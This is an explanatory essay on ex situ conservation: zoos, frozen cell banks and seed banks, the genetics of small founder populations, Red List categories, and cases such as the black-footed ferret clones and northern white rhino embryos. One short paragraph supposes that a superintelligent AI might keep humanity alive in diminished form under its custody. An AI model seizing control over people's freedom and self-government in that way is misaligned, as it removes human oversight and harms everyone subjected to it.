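# Zoos, frozen zoos and seed banks: what survives when a species or a people is kept in diminished form

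## Keeping a species alive away from its way of life

Ex situ conservation keeps a species alive outside its natural habitat, in places such as zoos, botanic gardens, freezers or seed stores. In situ conservation protects a species and its habitat where the species naturally lives. In *Captive for Life*, the legal scholar Braverman (2014) dates the spread of these Latin terms among conservation biologists to the 1980s, when zoo staff in particular wanted less emotive words than "captive" and "wild". The terms then entered treaty law. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms* defines ex situ conservation as "the conservation of components of biological diversity outside their natural habitats".

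The *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014), from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), give a fuller definition. Under them, an organism is ex situ when people confine it more tightly than it would naturally live, it has lost many of its natural ecological processes, and people manage it to some degree. In practice, keepers control its climate, food, water, shelter and breeding, and keep predators out. Dried seeds and frozen cells also count as ex situ. The boundary is not sharp, since rangers also put out food, burn vegetation and control predators in many places that a visitor would call wild.

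### Bodies, cells and seeds

A captive population consists of whole animals or plants that feed, age and breed. The animals retain the behaviour they are born with and some of what they would have learned in the wild. But they live without the predators, seasonal journeys, contests for mates and most of the other species they evolved alongside. Captivity also creates its own selection pressures, because the animals that breed best in a pen leave the most young, and these may not be the ones that would do best outside it.

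A frozen zoo keeps skin cells, sperm, eggs or embryos rather than whole animals. They are stored in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C, where chemical activity almost stops. A laboratory may be able to use their genetic material decades later, but producing an animal also requires a living female of the same or a closely related species to carry the pregnancy, and then adults to raise the newborn.

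A seed already contains an embryo plant and its first supply of food, so it can grow without a parent. Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023), in *Extinct in the Wild*, describe seed banking as a way to pause the turnover of generations, potentially for hundreds of years, though some species' seeds do not survive drying. They surveyed 39 plant species with no wild population left and predicted that about 89 per cent of those they could model have seeds fit for banking. Dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of the 39. A seed bank does not preserve a plant's pollinators, soil fungi or neighbouring plants. The stored plant also stays as it was in the year of collection while its old habitat changes.

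Cold storage protects a species' genes best but preserves almost none of its way of life. More of that survives in a living herd, although the herd loses some of its genetic variety with every generation.

### Founders and the arithmetic of loss

A founder is a wild individual whose descendants make up a captive population. Apart from new mutations, all of the population's genetic diversity comes from its founders, so their number limits how much it can have. Biologists often measure this diversity as heterozygosity, the chance that the two copies of a gene in one individual differ. On average, N unrelated founders carry a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the heterozygosity of the wild population they came from. Thirty founders carry about 98 per cent of it and four carry 87.5 per cent. Rare gene versions are preserved much less well, because a small group of founders is likely to lack them.

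The usual advice is to start a captive population with at least 30 to 50 founders. Smith and colleagues could find founder numbers for 13 of the animal species that now survive only in human care, and eight of those started with fewer than 30. At least seven of the plant populations descended from a single individual. *Analysing the pedigree to identify undesirable losses of genetic diversity* traces the captive population of Cuvier's gazelle, a North African antelope, to one male and three females. The marbled teal in European zoos descend from nine birds that collectors took from the Basra wetlands of Iraq in 1948. After more than 70 years of captive breeding, they are less genetically diverse than the wild Iraqi population, according to *Demographic and conservation genomic assessment of the threatened marbled teal (Marmaronetta angustirostris)*.

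Loss continues after the founding. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, so some versions drop out by chance, a process called genetic drift. The expected heterozygosity after t generations is

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

where Ne is the effective population size: the size of an idealised population, with every adult equally likely to become a parent, that would lose diversity as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the head count. A herd with one breeding male and 24 breeding females has 25 adults and an effective size of just under four, since half of every calf's genes come from the same father. Captive groups often have this problem even without a dominant male. *Genetic diversity in ex situ populations of the endangered Leontopithecus chrysomelas*, on a small Brazilian monkey, describes how managers pair up many couples and a few of them produce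 most of the young.

Smith and colleagues estimate that the effective size of captive populations of threatened animals averages 0.26 of the head count. They take 500 as the minimum effective size for an isolated population, which requires about 1,900 living animals. Four in five of the animal populations they could count were smaller than that, and half had fewer than 500 animals. They treat these thresholds as warnings and do not consider a species lost if it falls below them.

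Breeding programmes commonly aim for an easier target, which *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs is critical* gives as keeping 90 per cent of wild genetic diversity for 100 years. The shorter a species' generations, the larger the population it needs to meet this target. By the formula, a species with ten-year generations goes through ten in a century and needs an effective size of about 48, while one with two-year generations goes through fifty and needs nearly 240. At the average ratio of effective to actual size, those are populations of roughly 180 and 910 animals. Both calculations leave out the diversity lost when the population was founded. A population with four founders starts with 87.5 per cent of wild diversity, which is already below the target.

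Inbreeding, or mating between relatives, becomes unavoidable once every possible mate descends from the same few animals. It does harm because many damaging gene versions have little effect unless an animal inherits them from both parents, and relatives tend to carry the same ones. Keepers of black lion tamarins in Europe saw bone deformities, cleft lips, gallbladder illness and widespread infertility. *Genetic monitoring in ex situ populations of the endangered primate Leontopithecus chrysopygus* reports that five captive animals then came from Brazil and the new pairs produced healthy litters. This worked because there were less closely related tamarins elsewhere, which is not an option when a whole species descends from one small captive group.

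### A refuge that is supposed to be temporary

Ex situ care exists mainly to keep a population safe until somebody has dealt with whatever was killing it. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 9. Ex-situ Conservation* (2006), governments are to use it predominantly to complement work in the wild, and to reintroduce threatened species to their natural habitats. IUCN's guidelines allow other uses, such as research into a disease or raising vulnerable young for later release.

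Keeping a species in captivity sometimes works very well. The Mauritius kestrel was down to four wild birds in 1974, and the environmentalist Norman Myers argued in 1979 that the money spent on saving it might do more good elsewhere. *Species down to the last 50 animals can recover* (Mongabay, 2026) reports that captive breeding, releases and predator control brought the bird back into the hundreds. The European bison had disappeared from the wild by 1927 and returned from 54 captive animals. Flights from Abu Dhabi to Chad began carrying scimitar-horned oryx back to the Sahel in 2016, and about 600 descendants of zoo herds now graze there, according to *The scimitar-horned oryx was declared extinct in the wild in 2000* (Science Blog Editorial Team, 2026).

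The overall record is more even. Smith and colleagues identified 95 species that had at some point since 1950 survived only in human care. By 2022, 12 of them had wild populations again, 11 had died out completely, and 72 were still waiting. For 41 species nobody had ever attempted a return. The Catarina pupfish, a small Mexican freshwater fish, vanished from its springs in 1994 and then from captivity about twenty years later, partly because its keepers coordinated badly, as Mongabay reported. An attempt can also fail late. The effort to bring back Spix's macaw, a blue Brazilian parrot, collapsed in controversy, by the account of Hammer (2026), in *Brazil’s Beautiful Blue Bird Was the Star of the Animated Hit 'Rio.’*

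The zoo experts whom Braverman interviewed all said that people should first save a species that has nowhere to go back to, and then see what happens. The philosopher Robert Loftin, whom Braverman quotes, argues that habitat may reappear or public attitudes may shift, and that a species in a cage keeps "some future alternatives open to some extent". Chris Draper of the Born Free Foundation, an animal welfare charity, told Braverman that catching the last individuals is pointless unless someone is also restoring their habitat, and that captive breeding may be a costly diversion. The environmental philosopher Rolston (2004), in *In Situ and Ex Situ Conservation*, worries that developers will find it easier to bulldoze a place if they can point to its plants safe in a garden.

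Loftin's argument is good for the first few decades. It weakens with time in a living population, because the animals that might be released become less and less like those taken from the wild. Smith and colleagues conclude that captivity cannot prevent extinction indefinitely. Frozen cells and seeds keep their value longer, though someone has to keep paying for cold storage.

### Genome, individuals and way of life

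"Saving a species" can mean saving its genome, some living individuals, or its way of life. The genome is the full set of genetic instructions, along with the variation between individuals. The way of life includes what the individuals do all day, where they go, what they eat, what eats them, and what the young learn from the old. A freezer can preserve the genome without any living individuals, and a zoo can keep individuals for generations after their way of life has gone.

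Rolston thinks a species' way of life is part of what it is. "A plant is what it is where it is," he writes, and he describes a Californian island shrub that botanists had moved to a mainland garden as an amputated species. By the same reasoning, a wolf in a zoo "used to be a wolf". This seems too strong, and Rolston himself supplies much of the case against it. He accepts that when people put plants back and leave them alone, natural selection resumes and the plants are wild again after a generation or so. If so, something kept in the garden must have preserved the species in the meantime.

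That reply works for plants because they inherit nearly everything they need, but many animals also depend on what they learn from one another. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, defines culture, following the biologists Laland and Hoppitt, as behaviour typical of a group that its members share and that relies on socially learned information. Migration routes, feeding techniques and calls can all qualify. Rolston, writing two decades earlier, granted that geese learn their routes by following other geese, but he held that only humans have "cumulative" culture, which each generation builds on. Even on his view, a healthy flock with intact genes can lose a route when no living goose has flown it, because the young have nobody to follow.

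Captive breeding often loses learned behaviour, and *Social learning and culture in birds* notes that researchers have done little to measure how much this loss harms birds after release. The review advises choosing older adults as founders because they have had time to learn, although their age would not matter to a manager considering only genes.

### Five criteria

Five criteria help to show what a rescue has kept.

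- Numbers: are there enough individuals, with enough genetic diversity, for the population to last?
- Freedom: can individuals move about, find food, choose mates and leave?
- Welfare: how well does life go for each individual, in health, in comfort and in what it feels?
- Culture: does what earlier generations learned still reach the young through use?
- Self-government: does the group make its own rules and decide its own future, or does a custodian, meaning whoever holds the power to keep or end the conditions it depends on?

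Only numbers apply straightforwardly to plants, which cannot roam and, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. Numbers, freedom and welfare apply to both animals and people. Culture applies to people and, in a more limited sense, to animals that learn from one another. Self-government applies only to people, because a herd may have leaders but cannot make laws or refuse the terms on which it is kept.

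The criteria can conflict. Zoo-raised animals typically face hardship after release, as the Center for Humans and Nature's *How to Care while Conserving Zoo Animals* points out, so release can reduce an animal's welfare even as it gives the animal more freedom and perhaps increases the species' numbers. Conservationists have settled on putting the group first. IUCN's guidelines ask for efforts to reduce suffering, but they require an ex situ programme to mainly benefit something larger than the individual, such as a population or a species. Few people would accept that priority for humans, and the philosopher Tom Regan, whom Braverman cites, objected to it even for animals, on the ground that individuals have rights and species do not.

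Some writers on artificial intelligence think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might keep humanity alive because doing so would take very little of its resources. That would settle whether any people survive, and perhaps how many, but not whether they could go where they liked, live good lives and keep their languages and customs, or who would be in charge.

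## Species that survive only in captivity: Père David's deer and the Socorro dove

Père David's deer, or milu, is a wetland deer from China. After more than 35 years of releases, over 9,000 live across its native range. The Socorro dove comes from a single Mexican island in the Pacific. Collectors took it into captivity in 1925, about 37 dove generations ago, and nobody had yet tried to return it to the wild when Smith and colleagues surveyed such species in 2022. IUCN then listed both species as Extinct in the Wild on its Red List, a register of extinction risk.

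Smith and colleagues think a category this broad obscures which species are in the most danger. They find it "not credible" to give the deer the same rank as the Catarina pupfish, and ask whether the pupfish might still exist if its status had shown how precarious it was.

### Where the Red List draws the line

Under the Red List's rules, a species is Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". It is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in cultivation, in captivity, or as a naturalised population (one that people introduced and that now sustains itself) well outside its past range. Smith and colleagues know of only one species listed for the last reason, a Japanese fish called the kunimasu. For either status, surveyors must have searched the species' known and likely habitat throughout its historic range, at suitable times of day and year, without finding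 a single individual.

These searches take time. Smith and colleagues found that a species is typically listed as Extinct in the Wild 11 years after anyone last saw it there. In 2022 the Red List had 82 species in that category and another 58 listed as Critically Endangered and possibly extinct in the wild.

The IUCN places these species closer to extinction than any others that still exist, but it does not count them as "threatened", a term it reserves for three categories of species that still live in the wild. The December 2026 update lists 50,633 threatened species among 180,090 assessed, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). That total excludes every species that exists only in zoos and gardens. Red List assessors also do not examine whether a captive population is likely to last. They confirm that it exists and otherwise assess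 only the wild population, which these species no longer have.

Until 2019, the IUCN Red List classed a plant that survived only in a botanic garden as Extinct in the Wild, but one that survived only as stored seed as Extinct. The plant scientists Dalrymple and Abeli (2019), in *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List*, pointed out that IUCN already counted seeds in the soil as immature individuals, so a species could still count as existing after every grown plant had died. They saw no reason to treat stored seeds differently. Listing a species as Extinct also removes it from the frameworks that direct conservation work.

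They proposed that a plant or fungus should count as Extinct in the Wild if adequate facilities hold viable seeds or spores, provided there is enough seed to attempt a restoration and good reason to think it would stay alive. IUCN changed its guidance the same year, so Smith and colleagues include species that exist only in seed banks.

Two plants show why the old rule was poor. Assessors declared *Diplotaxis siettiana*, from the Spanish island of Alborán, extinct in 1998 although a college in Madrid had its seeds. Those seeds were later used to reintroduce the plant, which is now listed as Critically Endangered. *Bromus bromoideus*, a grass from the Ardennes, was officially extinct from around 1930 until someone found stored seeds by chance and grew them. Dalrymple and Abeli found that eight species on the global list of extinctions were still alive in living collections or seed stores.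 Reclassifying such species makes it more likely that someone will try to return them to the wild.

Dalrymple and Abeli's argument does not extend to frozen animal cells, because it depends on a seed's ability to start growing by itself in suitable conditions. A skin cell in liquid nitrogen cannot do that, and it is hard to call it an individual or to say that it lives in captivity. By the plain wording of the categories, a species becomes Extinct when its last animal dies, even if a laboratory holds its frozen cells. The status of frozen embryos is less clear, because an embryo is arguably an immature individual, though it still needs a female to carry it.

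### Seventy-two species in human care

Smith and colleagues concluded that ten of the 82 listed species did not belong in the category. Two had died out since their last assessment, three had probably never disappeared from the wild, and three were the same as species that still live there. They could not establish the status of the other two. This left 72 species, 33 animals and 39 plants.

Most of these captive populations began with few animals. The Alagoas curassow, a Brazilian forest bird, had five founders, of which three have living descendants. Keepers started with ten Hawaiian crows and 17 Spix's macaws, though only seven of the macaws are represented in today's population. The Kihansi spray toad, a tiny species from Tanzania, is the main exception, with 499 founders.

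The deer and the dove began almost level, with 18 and 17 animals. The deer were not fresh from the wild, since the last herd in China had lived in an imperial hunting park. Around 1900 the Duke of Bedford gathered survivors from European zoos on his English estate, and 11 of the 18 left descendants that survive today. By the founder formula, 11 unrelated animals carry about 95 per cent of the original heterozygosity and 17 carry about 97 per cent. On paper, then, the dove had a slightly better start than the deer. (The deer's real figure is probably lower, because animals from one park herd would have been related.)

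Many of the 72 species are also kept in very few places. Of the 30 animal species with usable records, 23 live in fewer than ten institutions each, and six plant species grow in only one each. A disease outbreak or a garden's bankruptcy could wipe out such a species. Spreading the animals over more sites reduces that danger but splits an already small population into smaller ones, unless zoos keep moving animals between sites.

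Zoos organise these moves through breeding programmes, but many recommendations are not carried out. An analysis of North American programmes in general, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that zoos made 57 per cent of recommended transfers and only 20 per cent of recommended pairings. At least eight of the species in the category live in more than one region, and none has a global programme. Smith and colleagues found no studbook, the pedigree record on which planned breeding usually relies, for ten of the 32 animal species in institutions. All ten were fish, amphibians or invertebrates, which usually breed in groups where the parents can't be identified. Managers can still use group-level methods for these animals, as the keepers of Polynesian *Partula* tree snails do.

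The 12 species that have returned to the wild since 1950 vary widely in how threatened they are. The European bison is now Near Threatened, the Yarkon bream (an Israeli river fish) is Vulnerable, and the Alborán plant is still Critically Endangered. The 11 that died out in human care include the St Helena olive and the Pinta giant tortoise of the Galápagos. Conservationists have tried releasing 22 of the 33 animal species now classed as Extinct in the Wild, but only nine of the 39 plants.

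### What 37 generations cost

The drift formula from the previous section shows how much genetic diversity a population can lose in captivity over a period as long as the dove's. There is no record of the dove's effective population size over the past century, so the sizes below are illustrative and assumed constant. The middle column converts each one to a head count, using the average ratio of effective size to head count, 0.26.

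| Effective size | Approximate head count | Share kept after 37 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 15% |
| 25 | 96 | 47% |
| 50 | 192 | 69% |
| 100 | 385 | 83% |
| 500 | 1,923 | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in effective population size. Going from 10 to 50 saves more than half of the original diversity, while going from 100 to 500 saves another 13 percentage points and takes about 1,500 more animals.

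The usual target of keeping 90 per cent of wild genetic diversity for a century is hard to meet for a bird that breeds this quickly. If all 17 founding doves left descendants, the population started with 97 per cent. To meet the target, it would have needed an effective size of about 245 in every generation since 1925, or roughly 940 birds at the average ratio of effective to actual population size.

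Assuming a constant size is optimistic, because nearly every captive population is tiny at some point. One generation at an effective size of five removes a tenth of the remaining genetic diversity, more than would be lost in 37 generations at 500. Later growth slows further loss but doesn't restore what was lost, so the 9,000 deer in China have the variety that survived the early years, plus a little from new mutations.

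### Why 1,900 is not a cut-off

The minimum of about 1,900 animals corresponds to the effective size of 500 in the last row of the table. The formula still shows a 4 per cent loss at that size because it leaves out mutation, which slowly adds new variation. Some geneticists argue for an effective size of 1,000 to preserve a species' ability to evolve, which would double the minimum to more than 3,800 animals.

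Other researchers have asked how many animals a population needs to avoid dying out, rather than how many it needs to keep its genes. Smith and colleagues cite three reviews of such estimates, each covering many species. One found a median of 1,377 animals for a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. The other two used a stricter standard, a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, and found medians of 4,169 across species and 5,816 for vertebrates.

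Smith and colleagues have good reason to treat such numbers only as warnings. The estimates behind each median vary widely, and the right figure for a species depends on its biology, its surroundings and how well people manage it. It also depends on how "viable" is defined, as the gap between 1,377 and 5,816 shows.

The deer are a good reason for this caution. In 1900, anyone applying a threshold of even 50 animals, let alone 1,900, would have given up on them. But the deer are one of the successes, and species that died out from a similar start are much less famous. Small populations can recover, but the thresholds are still a fair guide to the odds.

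Even a large population can adapt to captivity, so Smith and colleagues also recommend that a species spend as little time as practicable solely in human care.

### Survival and recovery

The dove has survived for a century without recovering at all. IUCN measures recovery separately, through its Green Status of Species. A species counts as fully recovered only if it lives in every part of its natural range, including the parts from which people removed it, and in each part is viable and performs its ecological functions. These functions are its effects on its surroundings, such as grazing plants, carrying seeds or feeding predators.

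Assessors divide the range into parts and rate the species in each as absent, present, viable or functional. They combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 per cent. They also estimate how much lower the score would be without past conservation, and how far it would fall if conservation stopped now. A species that is Extinct in the Wild is absent from every part of its range, so it scores zero no matter how many live in captivity.

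Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, in the wild by 1972. Several countries then bred it in captivity and released it, and IUCN describes it as the first large mammal to return to the wild through captive breeding across borders. The Red List moved it from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2011 and to Near Threatened on 3 December 2026. As Hooray News reported, more than 1,200 mature oryx now live wild in Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Further releases are under way in Saudi Arabia and planned in Jordan.

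Saudi Arabia alone has about 3,064 oryx in 11 reintroduced populations, according to Hameed (2026), in *Arabian oryx upgraded to near-threatened status after decades of Saudi conservation*. The two figures probably differ because IUCN counts only mature animals that it considers wild, while the Saudi number appears to be a total. Hameed also reports that the Saudi herds retain over 90 per cent of the species' genetic diversity, which would meet the usual target for a captive population.

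The same update shows that a Red List category is a poor measure of recovery. The sei whale also improved, from Endangered to Vulnerable, and has around 45,000 mature individuals, according to *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026). The oryx is now in a safer category than the whale, which is nearly forty times as numerous. The whale remains Vulnerable because its population may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level, and a steep decline can qualify a species as threatened under the Red List's criteria. Any species with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals is also classed as at least Vulnerable, but the oryx now has a couple of hundred more than that.

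The oryx's return is still real, because the animals find their own food in a desert where there were none fifty years ago. But much of Arabia still has no oryx, and building, overgrazing and worsening droughts threaten the existing herds. A Green Status assessment would have to count the empty areas against the species.

Released animals do not count for the Red List until its assessors consider them wild, so population size does not explain why some species leave the Extinct in the Wild category and others stay. *The scimitar-horned oryx was declared extinct in the wild in 2000* reports that this African relative of the Arabian oryx is now listed as Endangered because of around 600 animals in Chad. In 2022 China had fifteen times as many Père David's deer, but the species was still listed as Extinct in the Wild. Smith and colleagues describe those deer as living in "varying degrees of 'wildness'".

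A safer habitat also doesn't determine whether a species leaves the Extinct in the Wild category. Dalrymple, Abeli, Ewen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Threats and Ecosystem Intactness to Enable Action*, sorted species in the category by the obstacles to their return. They put Père David's deer among those whose original threats managers have removed or reduced to a tolerable level, and the scimitar-horned oryx among those that still needed exceptionally difficult work on the ground. The oryx has since left the category anyway.

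For many other species, the obstacle to returning to the wild is whatever destroyed them there. Hunting killed off the wild Arabian oryx, and governments can restrain hunters. The *Partula* snails are harder to protect because an introduced flatworm still eats them in the Society Islands, where conservationists have returned ten species. The forests of Guam remain unfit for the Guam kingfisher, so in 2022 its keepers were considering a release on Palmyra Atoll, outside its native range. Blue-tailed skinks from Christmas Island have already gone to the Cocos (Keeling) Islands for the same reason. Nobody knows where seven South American shrub species of the genus *Brugmansia* grew in the wild.

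The banded allotoca, a small Mexican fish, has no habitat that managers can repair and no suitable alternative site. For such species, *Addressing Threats and Ecosystem Intactness to Enable Action* recommends maintaining the captive population and regularly checking whether any site has become fit for release.

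## Cells in a freezer: the northern white rhino and the black-footed ferret

Frozen cells can restore genes that a captive population has lost. Once the last animals can no longer breed, those cells may be most of what is left for rebuilding the population. Stored cells have already added to the gene pool of the black-footed ferret, a North American predator that feeds mainly on prairie dogs. The northern white rhino, a central African subspecies, has only two females left, so its survival depends on laboratory work.

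### From a piece of skin to a cell line

A cell line usually starts with a small piece of skin, often from an ear. Technicians chop it up, loosen the cells with enzymes and leave them in a warm flask of nutrients, where they divide for several weeks. They then add a chemical antifreeze to keep ice crystals from tearing the cells apart, cool the vials slowly and lower them into liquid nitrogen. Thawed cells start dividing again, so one sample can supply laboratories for decades. Marlys Houck, curator of the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, told NBC San Diego that her team can still collect living samples 24 or even 48 hours after an animal dies.

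The pathologist Kurt Benirschke started that collection in 1975, when, according to the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, nobody knew what the samples would be used for. It is now the largest of its kind, with over 11,500 cell lines from more than 1,300 species and subspecies, according to the alliance's *Frozen Zoo*. In 2023 the alliance said the collection was growing by about 245 new individuals a year.

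Those totals average fewer than nine cell lines per species. Nearly every line comes from a different animal, so the average species in the freezer has far fewer donors than the usual 30 to 50 founders. Nine unrelated donors would still carry about 94 per cent of the wild population's heterozygosity.

### Getting an animal back

Frozen sperm is the easiest material to use, because a vet can inseminate a living female with it. Ferret keepers have bred healthy kits from sperm stored for up to 20 years. Eggs are much larger and hold more water, so they freeze badly. Laboratories therefore tend to fertilise fresh eggs and freeze the embryos.

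Making an animal from skin cells takes more work. In cloning by nuclear transfer, a technician removes the nucleus from an egg of the same or a related species and fuses the egg with a stored skin cell. The egg's contents reset the skin cell's nucleus so that it behaves like the nucleus of a new embryo. The technician then transfers the resulting embryo to a surrogate mother. Most of these embryos die, and the survivors are genetic twins of the donor, of the same sex, so cloning can bring back an individual's genes but can't produce new combinations of them.

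Stem cells could get round that limit. Researchers can switch on a few genes in a skin cell so that it can again become almost any tissue, then try to turn it into an egg or a sperm. Japanese scientists have bred mice from eggs made this way. In 2022, a team reported turning northern white rhino cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm, which are still several difficult steps from a working egg.

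### The ibex that lived for minutes

The Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, was the first extinct animal to be cloned. Vets took skin from the last one, a female called Celia, in 1999, and a falling tree killed her the following January. A team led by José Folch in Zaragoza fused her cells with eggs from domestic goats and made more than 400 embryos. They placed embryos in 57 surrogates, either Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids. Seven became pregnant, and one carried a kid to term. The kid was born in July 2003 with badly deformed lungs and died within minutes.

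Better technique might have saved the kid, but not the subspecies. All the cells came from one female, so every clone would have been female, and by then there were no Pyrenean ibex left for them to breed with. Crossing them with males of another ibex subspecies would have produced offspring with only half their genes from the Pyrenean ibex.

### An eighth founder for the ferrets

The black-footed ferret did have a population to rejoin. Biologists thought it extinct until 1981, when a ranch dog in Wyoming brought home a dead one, which led them to a surviving colony. Disease then spread through the colony, and between 1985 and 1987 biologists caught the last 18 ferrets. Every black-footed ferret born in the next three decades descended from seven of these.

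A black-footed ferret called Willa left no surviving descendants. When she died in 1988, Wyoming's wildlife agency sent tissue from her to San Diego, eight years before anyone cloned a mammal from an adult cell. Her first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020. Two more, Antonia and Noreen, followed in 2023, as Scientific American's *How a Cloned Ferret Inspired a DNA Bank for Endangered Species* reports. Elizabeth Ann never bred, because vets had to remove her uterus. Antonia mated with a captive male and in June 2024 became the first clone of an endangered American species to produce young. She had three kits, two of which survived.

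Geneticists who sequenced Willa's genome found roughly three times as many unique variants as in the living ferrets they compared it with. The seven founders' descendants have been losing gene versions to drift for more than thirty years, but Willa's frozen cells have kept all of hers. The founder formula doesn't account for this drift, so it makes her contribution look small. Seven unrelated founders carry about 93 per cent of the original heterozygosity and eight carry about 94 per cent, and Willa was probably related to the other founders because she came from the same colony.

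So far, very few animals carry that variety. Each kit inherits half of Willa's genes, so two kits together carry about three quarters of her variants on average. More litters or clones could bring in the rest. This is an advantage of a cell line over a living founder, because any variants a living founder hasn't passed on are lost when it dies.

The clones also differ from Willa in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria have a small set of their own genes, which young inherit from the egg. The cloners used eggs from domestic ferrets, so the clones have domestic ferret mitochondria. Managers can breed these out because males don't normally pass on their mitochondria. If a clone's son mates with an ordinary black-footed female, their young will have black-footed ferret mitochondria and some of Willa's nuclear genes.

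The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance also supplied frozen skin cells for two clones of Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Central Asia. As with the ferret, the aim was to recover genes that the living population lacked.

### Two rhinos and 39 embryos

Najin and her daughter Fatu live under guard at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. The last male, Sudan, died in 2018. Neither female can carry a pregnancy, so BioRescue, a consortium led by the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research (Leibniz-IZW) in Berlin, collects eggs and flies them to a laboratory in Italy. Technicians there inject each egg with thawed sperm from a dead bull and freeze the embryos that develop. The surrogate mothers are southern white rhinos, a closely related subspecies that numbers in the thousands.

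Only 14 of the 119 eggs from the first eight collections became embryos, according to BioRescue. All 14 embryos came from Fatu's eggs. The team stopped taking eggs from Najin in 2021 after an ethical review.

Embryo transfer has worked once, with a southern white rhino embryo. In 2023 BioRescue put two such embryos into a surrogate called Curra, who became pregnant. IFLScience's *New embryo created from last surviving members* reports that a bacterial infection then killed her within an hour of her falling ill. Leibniz-IZW's *World’s first successful embryo transfer in rhinos* counted 13 transfers up to that point. BioRescue then moved on to pure northern white embryos, according to Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *BioRescue scientists produced three new embryos* (2025).

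None of these has produced a lasting pregnancy. Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the work had so far involved 39 embryos, six transfers, and two new surrogates that had already borne calves of their own. The six must exclude the 13 earlier transfers and appear to cover only northern white embryos. Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left, a mother and daughter* (2026) gave the same figures in September, and BioRescue had posted no further news by the end of that month. Both females were alive when Beauvoisin (2026), in *Kenya*, described a visit to them in October.

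BioRescue points out that human IVF took more than 100 attempts to succeed. That is a fair defence of six failures, but it is not very reassuring, because doctors had no shortage of patients. Every northern white egg now comes from one 26-year-old rhino, and her collection in early 2026 produced a single embryo. At one embryo per attempt, 39 embryos would allow only 39 attempts.

A first calf would also leave most of the genetic problem unsolved. A bull called Suni fathered 11 of the first 14 embryos, and one called Angalifu fathered the other three. A herd bred from them would have three founders, the two bulls and Fatu. Even if the three were unrelated, the herd would carry only about 83 per cent of the original heterozygosity, short of the usual 90 per cent target. The real figure would be lower because Suni and Fatu were related.

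Leibniz-IZW reports that living cells from 12 northern white rhinos are in storage. If the 12 animals were unrelated, they would carry about 96 per cent of the genetic variation in the population they came from. Most of the stored variation is in skin cells, so using it means either cloning rhinos, which nobody has done, or turning the cells into stem cells and then into eggs and sperm. The existing embryos might produce a few calves within years, but a lasting herd depends on the stem-cell work.

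### Who would raise the calf

A vial of cells preserves little more than a genome. It doesn't preserve a mother, companions, a habitat or anything that earlier animals learned. Cloning often loses the original mitochondria as well, as it did with the ferret and the ibex. The rhino embryos keep northern white rhino mitochondria, because they grow from Fatu's own eggs and the surrogate only carries the pregnancy.

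She would also raise the calf. White rhino calves stay with their mothers for two or three years, so this one would learn from a southern white where to graze, what to fear and how to behave around other rhinos. BioRescue's scientists have long hoped that a calf would be born while Najin and Fatu are alive, so that it could grow up with its own kind. Pregnancy lasts about 16 months, so a calf conceived at the end of 2026 would be born in spring 2028, when Najin would be 38, which is old for a white rhino.

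But the two females could probably teach little about living in the wild as a northern white. Both were born in a Czech safari park and moved in 2009 to Kenya, which is outside their subspecies' range. They have never had to find their way around the wet grasslands of South Sudan or north-eastern Congo. Any knowledge wild northern whites had of those grasslands was probably lost before BioRescue made its first embryo.

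This may not matter much for a rhino. Nobody has measured how much of a white rhino's behaviour is learned, but the two subspecies live in similar ways, and a southern surrogate could probably teach a calf most of what it needs. Keepers partly make up for the ferrets' lack of wild parents by moving the young to outdoor pens with burrows and live prairie dogs before release, and ferrets raised this way survive better. The loss would be greater for an animal that learns more from its elders.

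### The American cell bank

On 25 June 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to work with Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company best known for trying to recreate the woolly mammoth, on storing cells from protected species. News reports described a plan to bank cells from about 2,300 of these species, but the agency's *Department of the Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation* (2026) describes only a framework under which the two will "identify opportunities to expand biobanking efforts", choose priority species, set standards for data and train staff. It gives no number of species and commits no federal money.

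The 2,300 is Colossal's own goal and matches the number of species listed under the Endangered Species Act, which Phelan (2026), in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*, breaks down as 1,662 American and 638 foreign. Thirty individuals of each would mean 69,000 samples, which would take about 280 years at San Diego's rate of 245 new individuals a year. Many of the listed species are plants, whose seeds are often simpler to collect and store, and Colossal has far more money than a zoo. But someone still has to catch the animals, which Gabriela Mastromonaco of the Toronto Zoo told Zimmer and Einhorn (2026), in a *New York Times* article on the deal, means "tracking, trapping, immobilizing, and getting your hands on a lot of animals".

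The choice of custodian worries some conservationists. Zimmer and Einhorn report that the agreement lasts five years, that either side can end it, and that Colossal would then keep whatever it had collected with its own money, equipment or staff. Willa's cells were stored for 32 years before anyone could use them. Oliver Ryder, who works with San Diego's Frozen Zoo, called it "a bit of a risk" to rely on a for-profit company with a short record. Colossal's chief executive, Ben Lamm, replied that a company with enough capital is more likely to preserve the samples for the long term. Colossal was founded only in 2021, so nobody can test that yet.

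In *Colossal and Trump administration cooperate to sequence and store DNA* (2026), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne objects that Colossal will have sole use of the material. His claim goes further than the terms Zimmer and Einhorn describe, which give the company a right to use the samples but don't mention excluding others. Colossal has promised to publish the genomes for free but, as Phelan notes, hasn't explained whether it will try to make money from the cells.

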